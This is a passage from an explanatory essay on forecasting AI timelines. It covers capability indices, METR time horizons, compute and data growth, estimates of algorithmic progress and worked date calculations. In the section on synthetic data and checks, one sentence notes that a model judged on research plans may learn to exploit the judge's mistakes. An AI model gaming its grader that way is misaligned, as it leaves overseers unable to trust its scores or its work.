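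The researchers chose the values of a, c and d that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. An old model and a new one with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because models released between them share some benchmarks with each. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both using WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the ECI.

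On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. That is a straight line, and it sounds unremarkable. But the researchers also compared capability with METR's time horizons and found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69c − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which gives a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives 3 hours. Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies it by 7.6, doubling it about every four months. Forecasters describing the same models can therefore call progress linear if they measure capability, or exponential if they measure the horizon.

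The conversion explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so it can be far off for a single model. It also has the index's weaknesses. Companies specialise, and Claude models, for example, do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A forecaster interested in programming would therefore get a different trend from one interested in general ability. The researchers also think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. The even spacing of the scale comes partly from their choice of an S-shaped curve, so the straight line, though a real regularity in the data, is only weak evidence about whether progress is constant.

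### How METR measures the length of tasks

The time horizon is easier to interpret than an index because its unit is human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software and AI research. One 9-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an 8-hour one was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts at the tasks. AI models tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve for how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

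Between 2019 and early 2025, that horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Horizons at 80% success doubled at nearly the same rate but were four to six times shorter.

The choice of success rate can move a forecast by years. On the curve that Kwa and colleagues use, if a model's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon would be 13 times shorter and its 99% horizon about 200 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays a milestone by nine months, and requiring 99% delays it by about two and a half years. These figures are extrapolations, and Kwa and colleagues did not think they had enough tasks to measure very high success rates.

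METR has also struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January. Even so, Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates. In November, METR published results on another set with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

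### From benchmark tasks to real work

A model that can do an eight-hour benchmark task may not be able to do eight hours of someone's job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic in ways METR itself listed. A computer can score all the tasks, none involves working with anyone else, few limit the resources a model can use, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

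Kwa and colleagues looked into this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on them as on tidy ones. This matters to forecasters because a milestone comes a fixed number of months later if real work is harder by a constant factor, but the delay keeps growing if progress on real work is slower.

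In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that it is slower. He used OpenAI and Google figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

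OpenAI's headline figures are success rates for ranges of task length. According to the November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October rates with each range placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. That agrees with Naam's figure, although his includes adjustments and this one doesn't.

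The same curve crosses 50% at a little over two hours. March's rates give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes. Over seven months, the 80% horizon therefore grew by only 30%, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. Two points are little evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures extrapolate it to tasks much shorter than two hours. But if the pattern is real, Naam is right that agents are becoming reliable more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, and a forecaster who needs only 50% success has much less reason to revise.

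Google's figure is harder to use because its chart covers a single period and shows no trend. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fits Naam's general picture. It finds no significant speedup in the AI research process as a whole, though some parts of the work are becoming automated.

One possible reply to Naam is that the two kinds of measurement compare AI with different people. METR timed skilled people who were new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI agents performed as expected from the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam accepts that it could account for a factor of up to ten. A constant gap would also matter less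 than it sounds, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at four months each.

The internal figures also have problems. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and task lengths were estimates of how long a human would need. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also change what they delegate. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rates understate progress, and if they learn which jobs suit an agent, the rates overstate it.

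I would expect the kind of work to matter as much as its length.

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run its models. METR's November results also varied by type of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

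The Decoder's article on METR's "expenditure horizon" describes a test that compares what AI models and people achieve for the same money, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. At best, the AI was cheaper than people only for budgets of up to $3,300. METR considers the $2,500 figure very uncertain. But the result fits a pattern from its earlier tests, in which agents do well on small budgets and fall behind people as budgets grow.

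### A fixed compute requirement

A forecaster who has settled all three links for current models must still decide how to extend the relationship beyond those models. The oldest approach skips the intermediate steps and estimates the compute requirement directly.

Cotra's Biological Anchors report did this with several comparisons to nature. If the brain performs around 10^15 operations a second, a person has used about 10^24 by the age of 30, and that is the lowest anchor. The highest, about 10^41, is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. The anchors in between estimate the computation needed to train a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. That amount depends on how long the network must work before anyone can tell whether it did well, because each piece of feedback takes more computation on longer tasks.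 Cotra then gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one distribution. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the choice of anchor alone can move the date by 17 years.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from the scaling law instead of the brain. It estimates how low the loss must be before a judge can no longer easily tell a model's writing from an expert's. The amount by which the loss exceeds E measures how much evidence each token gives that a machine wrote the text. The smaller that amount, the more tokens a judge has to read to tell them apart. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the task and put the required length at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. It also assumed human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge.

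If the required length is 21,000 tokens, the middle of Epoch AI's range, a perfect judge would need about 400 tokens to tell the model's text from human writing. If telling them apart means reaching odds of ten to one, the model's error above E must fall to about 0.006, compared with Chinchilla's 0.247. According to the formula, that takes about 10^11 times Chinchilla's compute, or roughly 10^35 FLOP. Epoch AI regards such results as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a route that needs less compute than imitating human writing so closely. It therefore moves the requirement part of the way back towards 10^25 FLOP, to about 10^32 in this example.

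The result depends heavily on how perceptive human judges are, which Epoch AI calls perhaps its most subjective assumption. Its range for that factor is about 10 to 290. In the same example, before the adjustment, the requirement is 10^16 times Chinchilla's compute at the low end of that range and 10^6 times at the high end.

A training run that exceeds the forecast's compute requirement without reaching the milestone counts against a forecast of this kind. Such runs already count against the lowest biological anchor, taken by itself, because developers passed its requirement of 10^24 FLOP years ago. Epoch AI likewise lowered the probability it assigned to small requirements because a run of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Reaching the milestone with far less compute would refute a central estimate such as Cotra's, but not an upper bound.

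### A steady trend or diminishing returns

Other forecasters assume that capability will keep rising at its recent rate. The ECI supports this assumption so far. Epoch AI's version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The measurements are too noisy for one outlier to count against a steady trend, but several leading models in a row scoring well above or below the trend line would.

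The philosopher Toby Ord emphasises instead how much compute each improvement takes. Error falls as a small power of compute, so each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying compute by a larger factor, as the worked example above shows. This is consistent with a steady trend over time, because developers have increased their inputs exponentially. Even if each equal step took ten times as much compute as the last, progress could still follow a straight line.

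It is harder to know whether each tenfold increase in effective compute will keep adding the same number of index points. Suppose the next one adds 15 points and each one after that adds 10% less than the one before. A milestone 60 points away would then take almost five tenfold increases instead of four. One 120 points away would take about 15 instead of eight, and one 150 or more points away would never be reached. Diminishing returns like these can therefore matter far more to forecasts of distant milestones than to forecasts of nearby ones.

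If capability kept rising at the same rate after growth in spending had slowed, that would be evidence against diminishing returns, unless better methods made up the difference. But if effective compute is itself inferred from gains in capability, every tenfold increase will appear to add the same amount of capability, whether or not it does. A fairer test for diminishing returns compares models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute.

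### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. Their main argument is that an AI able to do everything a person can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. A related argument is that skills such as noticing one's own mistakes are useful for tasks of any length, so extending the horizon from one month to two may be easier than extending it from one hour to two.

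The assumption makes a large difference. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, instead of 40 at a constant four months each. Those ten doublings would raise a horizon of one working week to about 20 years of work. With the 10% reduction, any number of doublings would fit into 40 months.

Doubling times have become shorter since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the latest figure is about 3.6 months, compared with seven in the original study. Doubling times that keep shrinking would explain this drop, but so would a single increase in speed around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth. Evidence for continued shrinking would have to include several consecutive doublings since 2024, each faster than the last. Doubling times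 that stayed near four months for another two years would be strong evidence against it. A few new models cannot settle the question if their estimates have ranges as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

The argument from unlimited horizons also doesn't show when growth would speed up. Growth could slow first, because long tasks may require more judgement and coordination than short ones.

### The view that present methods cannot reach the milestone

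All these shapes assume that enough effective compute would suffice. Some researchers reject that and think, in terms of the bare model, that f levels off below K*, so no amount of effective compute would be enough until someone invents a different kind of system.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued this about language models for years. One of his arguments is that a model that produces text one token at a time can go wrong at every step. With a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error per step, it would get through 1,000 steps 37% of the time and through 10,000 steps almost never. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model can't recover from these errors. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the 31 failures they examined by a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1. Models have become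 better at recovering, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown accordingly.

A narrower version of the view fits the evidence better. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. A computer can't check whether a research direction is a good choice, or can do so only after months. If the milestone requires that kind of judgement, scaling up current methods might keep raising benchmark scores without ever reaching the milestone.

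It would count against this version if scores on judgement tasks rose steadily as developers scaled up the same methods. It would support it if those scores stayed flat while horizons on checkable tasks doubled several more times. Supporters also need to define "present methods" in advance, because otherwise they can call any successful advance a new method. A forecaster who finds the view plausible but unproven can assign it some probability and, for the case where it is true, estimate how long a new method would take to find.

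## Estimating how fast each input can grow

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster needs growth rates for the inputs. Compute is the easiest to measure, because outsiders can count chips and data centres. They can also measure the amount of training text, but not its quality. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure, because researchers infer it from the gains that compute and data don't explain.

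### Compute: spending, chips and the length of runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Because growth compounds, five years at the low end of that range would multiply compute by about 1,000, and five years at the high end by about 7,800. The estimate also depends on the starting year, since the average over the past decade is closer to fourfold a year.

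The compute used in a training run is its cost multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which implies that compute grows 5.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. If training budgets stopped rising, compute would grow by only about 50% a year.

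Company budgets provide a rough check on the fivefold trend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, Anthropic can buy about 6 times as much compute each year as the year before, and OpenAI about 4.5 times as much. These rates fall on either side of the trend. But the budgets also cover serving customers, so training compute could be growing more slowly than the totals.

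The figure for chips averages over very uneven progress. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. The average was 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. A forecaster who had fitted a trend to either half of the period alone would have missed that average badly.

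Some developers also get more or less performance per dollar than the average. Google's TPU v6e chip offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the best Nvidia Blackwell chip in the data. Part of that gap reflects Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. The study also uses the peak speeds on chips' specification sheets, which can be a poor guide to how much useful work the chips do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

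Longer training runs also add compute. A developer who lengthens runs from 60 days to 120 over four years increases compute by about 19% a year. Multiplying this by the other two factors would count it twice, because longer runs cost more and the growth in costs already reflects that.

Developers can't keep increasing compute by lengthening training runs, because a long run commits them to the chips and methods they had at the start. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and the developer cannot change either midway. For a run that must finish on a fixed date, effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), where L is the length of the run in years. This is greatest when L = 1/g. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and methods threefold, the best length is about eight months. If methods improve tenfold, it is about four and a half months.

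The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At these rates, the share of new chips used by a leading training run about doubles each year, which cannot continue indefinitely.

### The final run and the compute around it

A company's final training run is small compared with everything else its chips do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the computing power of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI affects the economy, puts one H100 running at full speed at roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a year. OpenAI's chips could therefore perform about 5 × 10^28 operations a year. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview of its findings, for xAI's Grok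 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1% of that. In practice, chips run well below full speed and many of them serve customers, but the gap is still large.

Anthropic's budget shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates, based on reports by The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The research and development figure includes experiments and abandoned training runs as well as final training runs.

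A developer can therefore increase the compute for its final runs faster than its total compute by giving those runs a larger share. If final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, as the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies, raising their share could add at most a one-time tenfold increase, which would leave no research compute for experiments.

Training compute can also fall from one model to the next. In a newsletter post from September 2025, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. That figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

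Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI instead expanded post-training on a smaller model. Post-training is everything that follows pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, which would have given OpenAI a reason to doubt that size alone was enough.

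A model trained with less total compute can perform better. Suppose a large model takes 100 units of compute for pre-training and 2 for post-training, while a smaller one takes 20 for each. The smaller model uses 40 units instead of 102. If post-training improves it as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, which is roughly what Epoch AI reports for early reasoning models on some benchmarks, it performs like a model with 200 units of pre-training. Reinforcement learning also takes less compute with a smaller model, because the model has to write out many attempts and uses less compute for each word.

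Post-training compute can grow quickly without adding much to total training compute only while it is a small part of that total. If it rises from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the total grows by 9%. Another tenfold increase, which makes the two stages equal, raises the total by 82%, and a third multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure.

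Forecasters who track only pre-training would have concluded from GPT-5 that compute had stopped growing. Tracking a company's total compute would have shown no such break, but it would also have counted experiments and customer use as training. A cleaner approach is to include both stages of the final training run in C and treat experiments as part of the research effort that improves A.

### Data: more text, synthetic text and practice environments

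Training sets have grown along with compute. If developers follow the Chinchilla result and expand model size and text in equal proportion, using five times as much compute each year requires about 2.2 (√5) times as much text. Actual growth has been slightly faster. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion in 2024, an increase of about 2.5 times a year.

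Counting tokens misses improvements in data quality. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to text that they select, mix and partly write with AI models. Patel and Han's measurements imply that newer public datasets reduce the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Most estimates of algorithmic progress already include such gains.

Synthetic data, which AI models write, frees developers from depending on what people have already published. So do practice environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. For example, an environment might contain a program with a bug and tests that pass once the model fixes it. Developers can produce more of both by spending more on compute and task designers, so the supply can grow with budgets. But its usefulness depends on whether someone can check the results.

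Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each mathematics problem of a certain kind. If it makes eight independent attempts at each problem, it will solve about 83% of the problems at least once. The developer can use a program to check the answers and then train the model on only the correct attempts, which are better than its average work. Without the check, 80% of the new training data would be wrong.

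Even a fairly good check of a model's answers can accept more wrong answers than right ones when the problems are hard. Suppose the check accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. If the model succeeds 20% of the time, 71% of the accepted answers are right, but if it succeeds 1% of the time, only 9% are. In mathematics and programming, developers can often make the check nearly perfect. A person or an AI model judging a research plan probably makes mistakes more than 10% of the time, and the model being judged may learn to exploit those mistakes.

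Practice environments also go out of date. A model learns very little from tasks it always solves or never solves. Developers therefore have to keep making harder tasks as models improve, and longer tasks take more compute per attempt. A company that doubles its number of environments may increase the number of useful ones by much less.

A single growth rate for data is therefore misleading. Forecasters can reasonably assume that useful data will keep growing with spending if their milestone is automated programming, but they should assume slower growth if it depends on good judgement about research.

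### Published rates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about 20, and each has a wide range of its own:

| Source | Saving in compute per year | Range | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Predicting text equally well, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Reaching the same capability, among the most capable models |
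| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

The ranges are not directly comparable. The first comes from a later fit to updated data, and the last is from MIRI's forecast for the following year, whose central value is 20. Ho's guess and MIRI's forecast use 80% intervals, while the ranges above them use 95%.

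The estimate of 6 times a year, from December 2025, starts from the capability scale that joins many benchmarks together. Its formula is

c = k × ln(F) + b

Here c is a model's capability, F is its training compute, b is the quality of its methods and data, and k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods and data stay the same. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

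Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Gaining that much from compute alone would have required e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year. As a consistency check, total capability rose by 0.55 units a year, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. At the same k, that implies that compute grew about 4.5 times a year, close to the rate Epoch AI measured directly.

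The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly saving, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold saving. A lower k means that additional compute helps less, so better methods and data must account for more of the observed gain. The researchers could not explain the low value for Llama 3.1 and trust it less than the others. The central estimate also rose from 6 to 9 when they followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones.

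Ho's guess of 10 times a year also covers post-training, for which there is little public data. He is uneasy about the guess because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods and data were about a million times more efficient than those of OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though the two models' designs are not very different. His own comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b suggests only 2 to 5 times a year. A forecaster could use 3 to 10 times a year as the central range for progress at the frontier and test the forecast at both ends.

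### Repeating an old result or advancing the frontier

MIRI's estimate of a 16- to 60-fold gain per year measures something different from the lower estimates. It covers catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to repeat a result someone has already achieved. Frontier progress is how much improved methods help a leading developer surpass every existing model.

Catch-up is easier to measure. Aaron Scher, who wrote MIRI's analysis, took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. Across scores, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. The average was a factor of 57 a year when he gave more weight to the scores he considered most informative.

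To measure frontier progress directly, researchers would need to know how well the methods of several years ago would have worked with today's compute, but nobody observes this. They therefore train families of models, with the same methods but different amounts of compute within each family, and extrapolate.

Suppose a company reaches some capability with 10^26 FLOP, and frontier methods improve fivefold over the next year. A developer starting from scratch then needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, but one that trains on the output of the company's model might need only 2 × 10^24. In that case, the compute needed to catch up has fallen 50-fold in a year, while frontier methods have improved only fivefold. A forecaster who applied the 50-fold rate to the frontier for three years would overestimate effective compute by a factor of 1,000.

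Catch-up can also be faster because followers know that the result is possible and can often find out how the leader achieved it. Scher notes that the gap between catch-up and frontier progress might be smaller if additional compute helps less and less at the frontier, because an improvement in methods there may then be worth a very large increase in compute.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that MIRI's method was unreliable. It gave a rate of about 9 times a year for a score of 20, 30,000 times for a score of 45 and 2 times for a score of 50. He suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his explanation was wrong but still thought the rates were too high, partly because developers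 increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

He also pointed out that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. *GATE* assumes that, within limits, every 10-fold to 100-fold increase in the compute used to run a model can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. A model that thinks for longer can therefore match an older model while using much less training compute, and a study that counts only training compute attributes the whole reduction to better methods.

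Shah and Scher disagreed more about method than about the future. Shah forecast that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall by a factor of about 13 in a year, and Scher thought this was quite likely.

Growth rates estimated over short periods can be especially implausible. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction recurred every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Epoch AI notes that the comparison may not reflect any improvement in methods, since two companies can differ in efficiency.

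*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This rate helps forecast what customers will pay, but it already includes the effect of cheaper chips. A forecaster who used it for A and then multiplied by growth in chip performance would count that effect twice.

### How research effort produces better methods

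A measured rate describes the past. To project it, a forecaster needs to know what would make it change. Many economic models use a law of research that goes back to the economist Charles Jones (1995), and *GATE* applies it to both chips and algorithms:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

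g = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If β is 0.4 and effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 24%. If β is zero, constant effort produces constant growth. A negative β would mean that past discoveries make new ones easier, so that progress speeds up even with constant effort.

λ describes how much additional effort helps at a given moment. If λ were 1, twice the effort would double the growth rate. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%.

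Now let effort grow at a steady continuous rate n. The growth rate g rises at a rate of λn because of the added effort and falls at a rate of βg because ideas get harder to find. When βg is larger than λn, progress slows down, and when it is smaller, progress speeds up. Growth therefore settles where the two are equal:

g = λn/β

For example, suppose effort doubles every year, so that n = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, g settles at 1.04, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^1.04, or about 2.8, each year. That is close to the factor of 3 a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, but I chose these values only to illustrate the law.

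If growth in effort then drops to 20% a year, algorithmic progress eventually slows to 1.3 times a year, but it is still 2.2 times a year after one year, 1.8 after three and 1.6 after five. A forecaster who cuts their estimate of algorithmic progress as soon as growth in hiring and budgets slows will therefore be too pessimistic about the next few years.

The ratio λ/β is one measure of the returns to research. In the example it is 1.5, so as long as effort grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of the returns range from below 1 to above 1 and are very uncertain.

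Estimates of the returns to research effort, meaning how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, depend on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If effort doubles each year and efficiency triples, the returns are ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If efficiency grows tenfold, they are about 3.3. But if half of that tenfold gain, measured on a log scale, came from larger training runs rather than research, the returns fall to about 1.7.

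The definition of effort matters just as much. Suppose a company's research staff grows by 50% a year, its experiment compute triples, and efficiency also triples. The returns are 2.7 if effort means staff and 1.0 if it means experiment compute. If both count equally, effort grows by a factor of √(1.5 × 3), or about 2.1, each year, and the returns are about 1.5. Josephson found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which is a reason to include experiments. *GATE* avoids the choice by measuring effort as total investment in research.

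Past growth also cannot show λ and β separately, because a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.2 gives the same steady rate as 0.6 with 0.4. After a sudden and lasting tenfold increase in research effort, both pairs eventually make efficiency about 32 times higher than it would otherwise have been. But the yearly gain in efficiency initially rises from 2.8 times to about 63 times with the higher values, and to only about 8 times with the lower ones. Two forecasters who agree about the past can therefore expect very different initial speedups if AI suddenly supplies much of the research effort.

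## Working out dates from different assumptions

Given a growth rate for each input and a distance to the milestone, a forecaster can calculate a date by simple division. Explaining why two forecasts give different dates is harder, because forecasters usually disagree about several things at once and only some of these disagreements affect the result.

### An invented example

Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI reports for the ECI. Two invented forecasters, P and Q, agree on this pace but explain it differently. P credits compute with 10 of the 15 points and software progress with 5. Q credits compute with 5 and software progress with 10. As long as both inputs grow at constant rates,

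years to the milestone = distance in points ÷ (yearly points from compute + yearly points from software)

| Distance to the milestone | Growth of every input | P's forecast | Q's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | As now | 60 ÷ (10 + 5) = 4 years | 60 ÷ (5 + 10) = 4 years |
| 120 points | As now | 8 years | 8 years |
| 60 points | Half as fast | 60 ÷ (5 + 2.5) = 8 years | 60 ÷ (2.5 + 5) = 8 years |
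| 120 points | Half as fast | 16 years | 16 years |

"Half as fast" means half as many factors of ten each year, so compute that had grown fivefold a year would grow about 2.2-fold a year. P's and Q's weights don't affect the date in any row, because both inputs always slow by the same proportion.

When growth is slower, the same disagreement about the distance to a milestone moves forecast dates further apart. If P thought the milestone was 60 points away and Q thought it was 120, their forecasts would differ by four years at the current pace and by eight years at half that pace.

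The same is true in units of effective compute. Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute. Reaching it takes 5.8 years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and 10.8 years if it grows 3.6-fold. Raising the requirement another thousandfold adds 2.9 years at the faster rate and 5.4 years at the slower one.

### Other people's inputs in Epoch AI's model

Published forecasts usually differ in more than one respect. Putting one group's inputs into another group's model can show whether the two groups disagree about the inputs or about something else.

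The Forecasting Research Institute had suitable inputs from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. The other 89 were experts on AI, other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, or existential risk in general.

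Rose Hadshar and the institute put these forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which derives its compute requirement from a scaling law. They kept most of Epoch AI's other inputs:

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
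| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The ranges are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, while the tournament's run from the median 5th-percentile forecast to the median 95th-percentile forecast. The 2036 median for Epoch AI's inputs is also later than the 2029 that Epoch AI gives for the same model. Epoch AI may have changed its default settings, since Hadshar also lists a higher Epoch AI range for algorithmic progress, of 2.2 to 5.6 times a year.

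The superforecasters' inputs delay the median by 29 years. Slower growth in spending accounts for the largest part of the delay, and slower algorithmic progress for almost as much. But the tournament did not ask for growth rates, so both inputs are inexact conversions of the answers it did collect.

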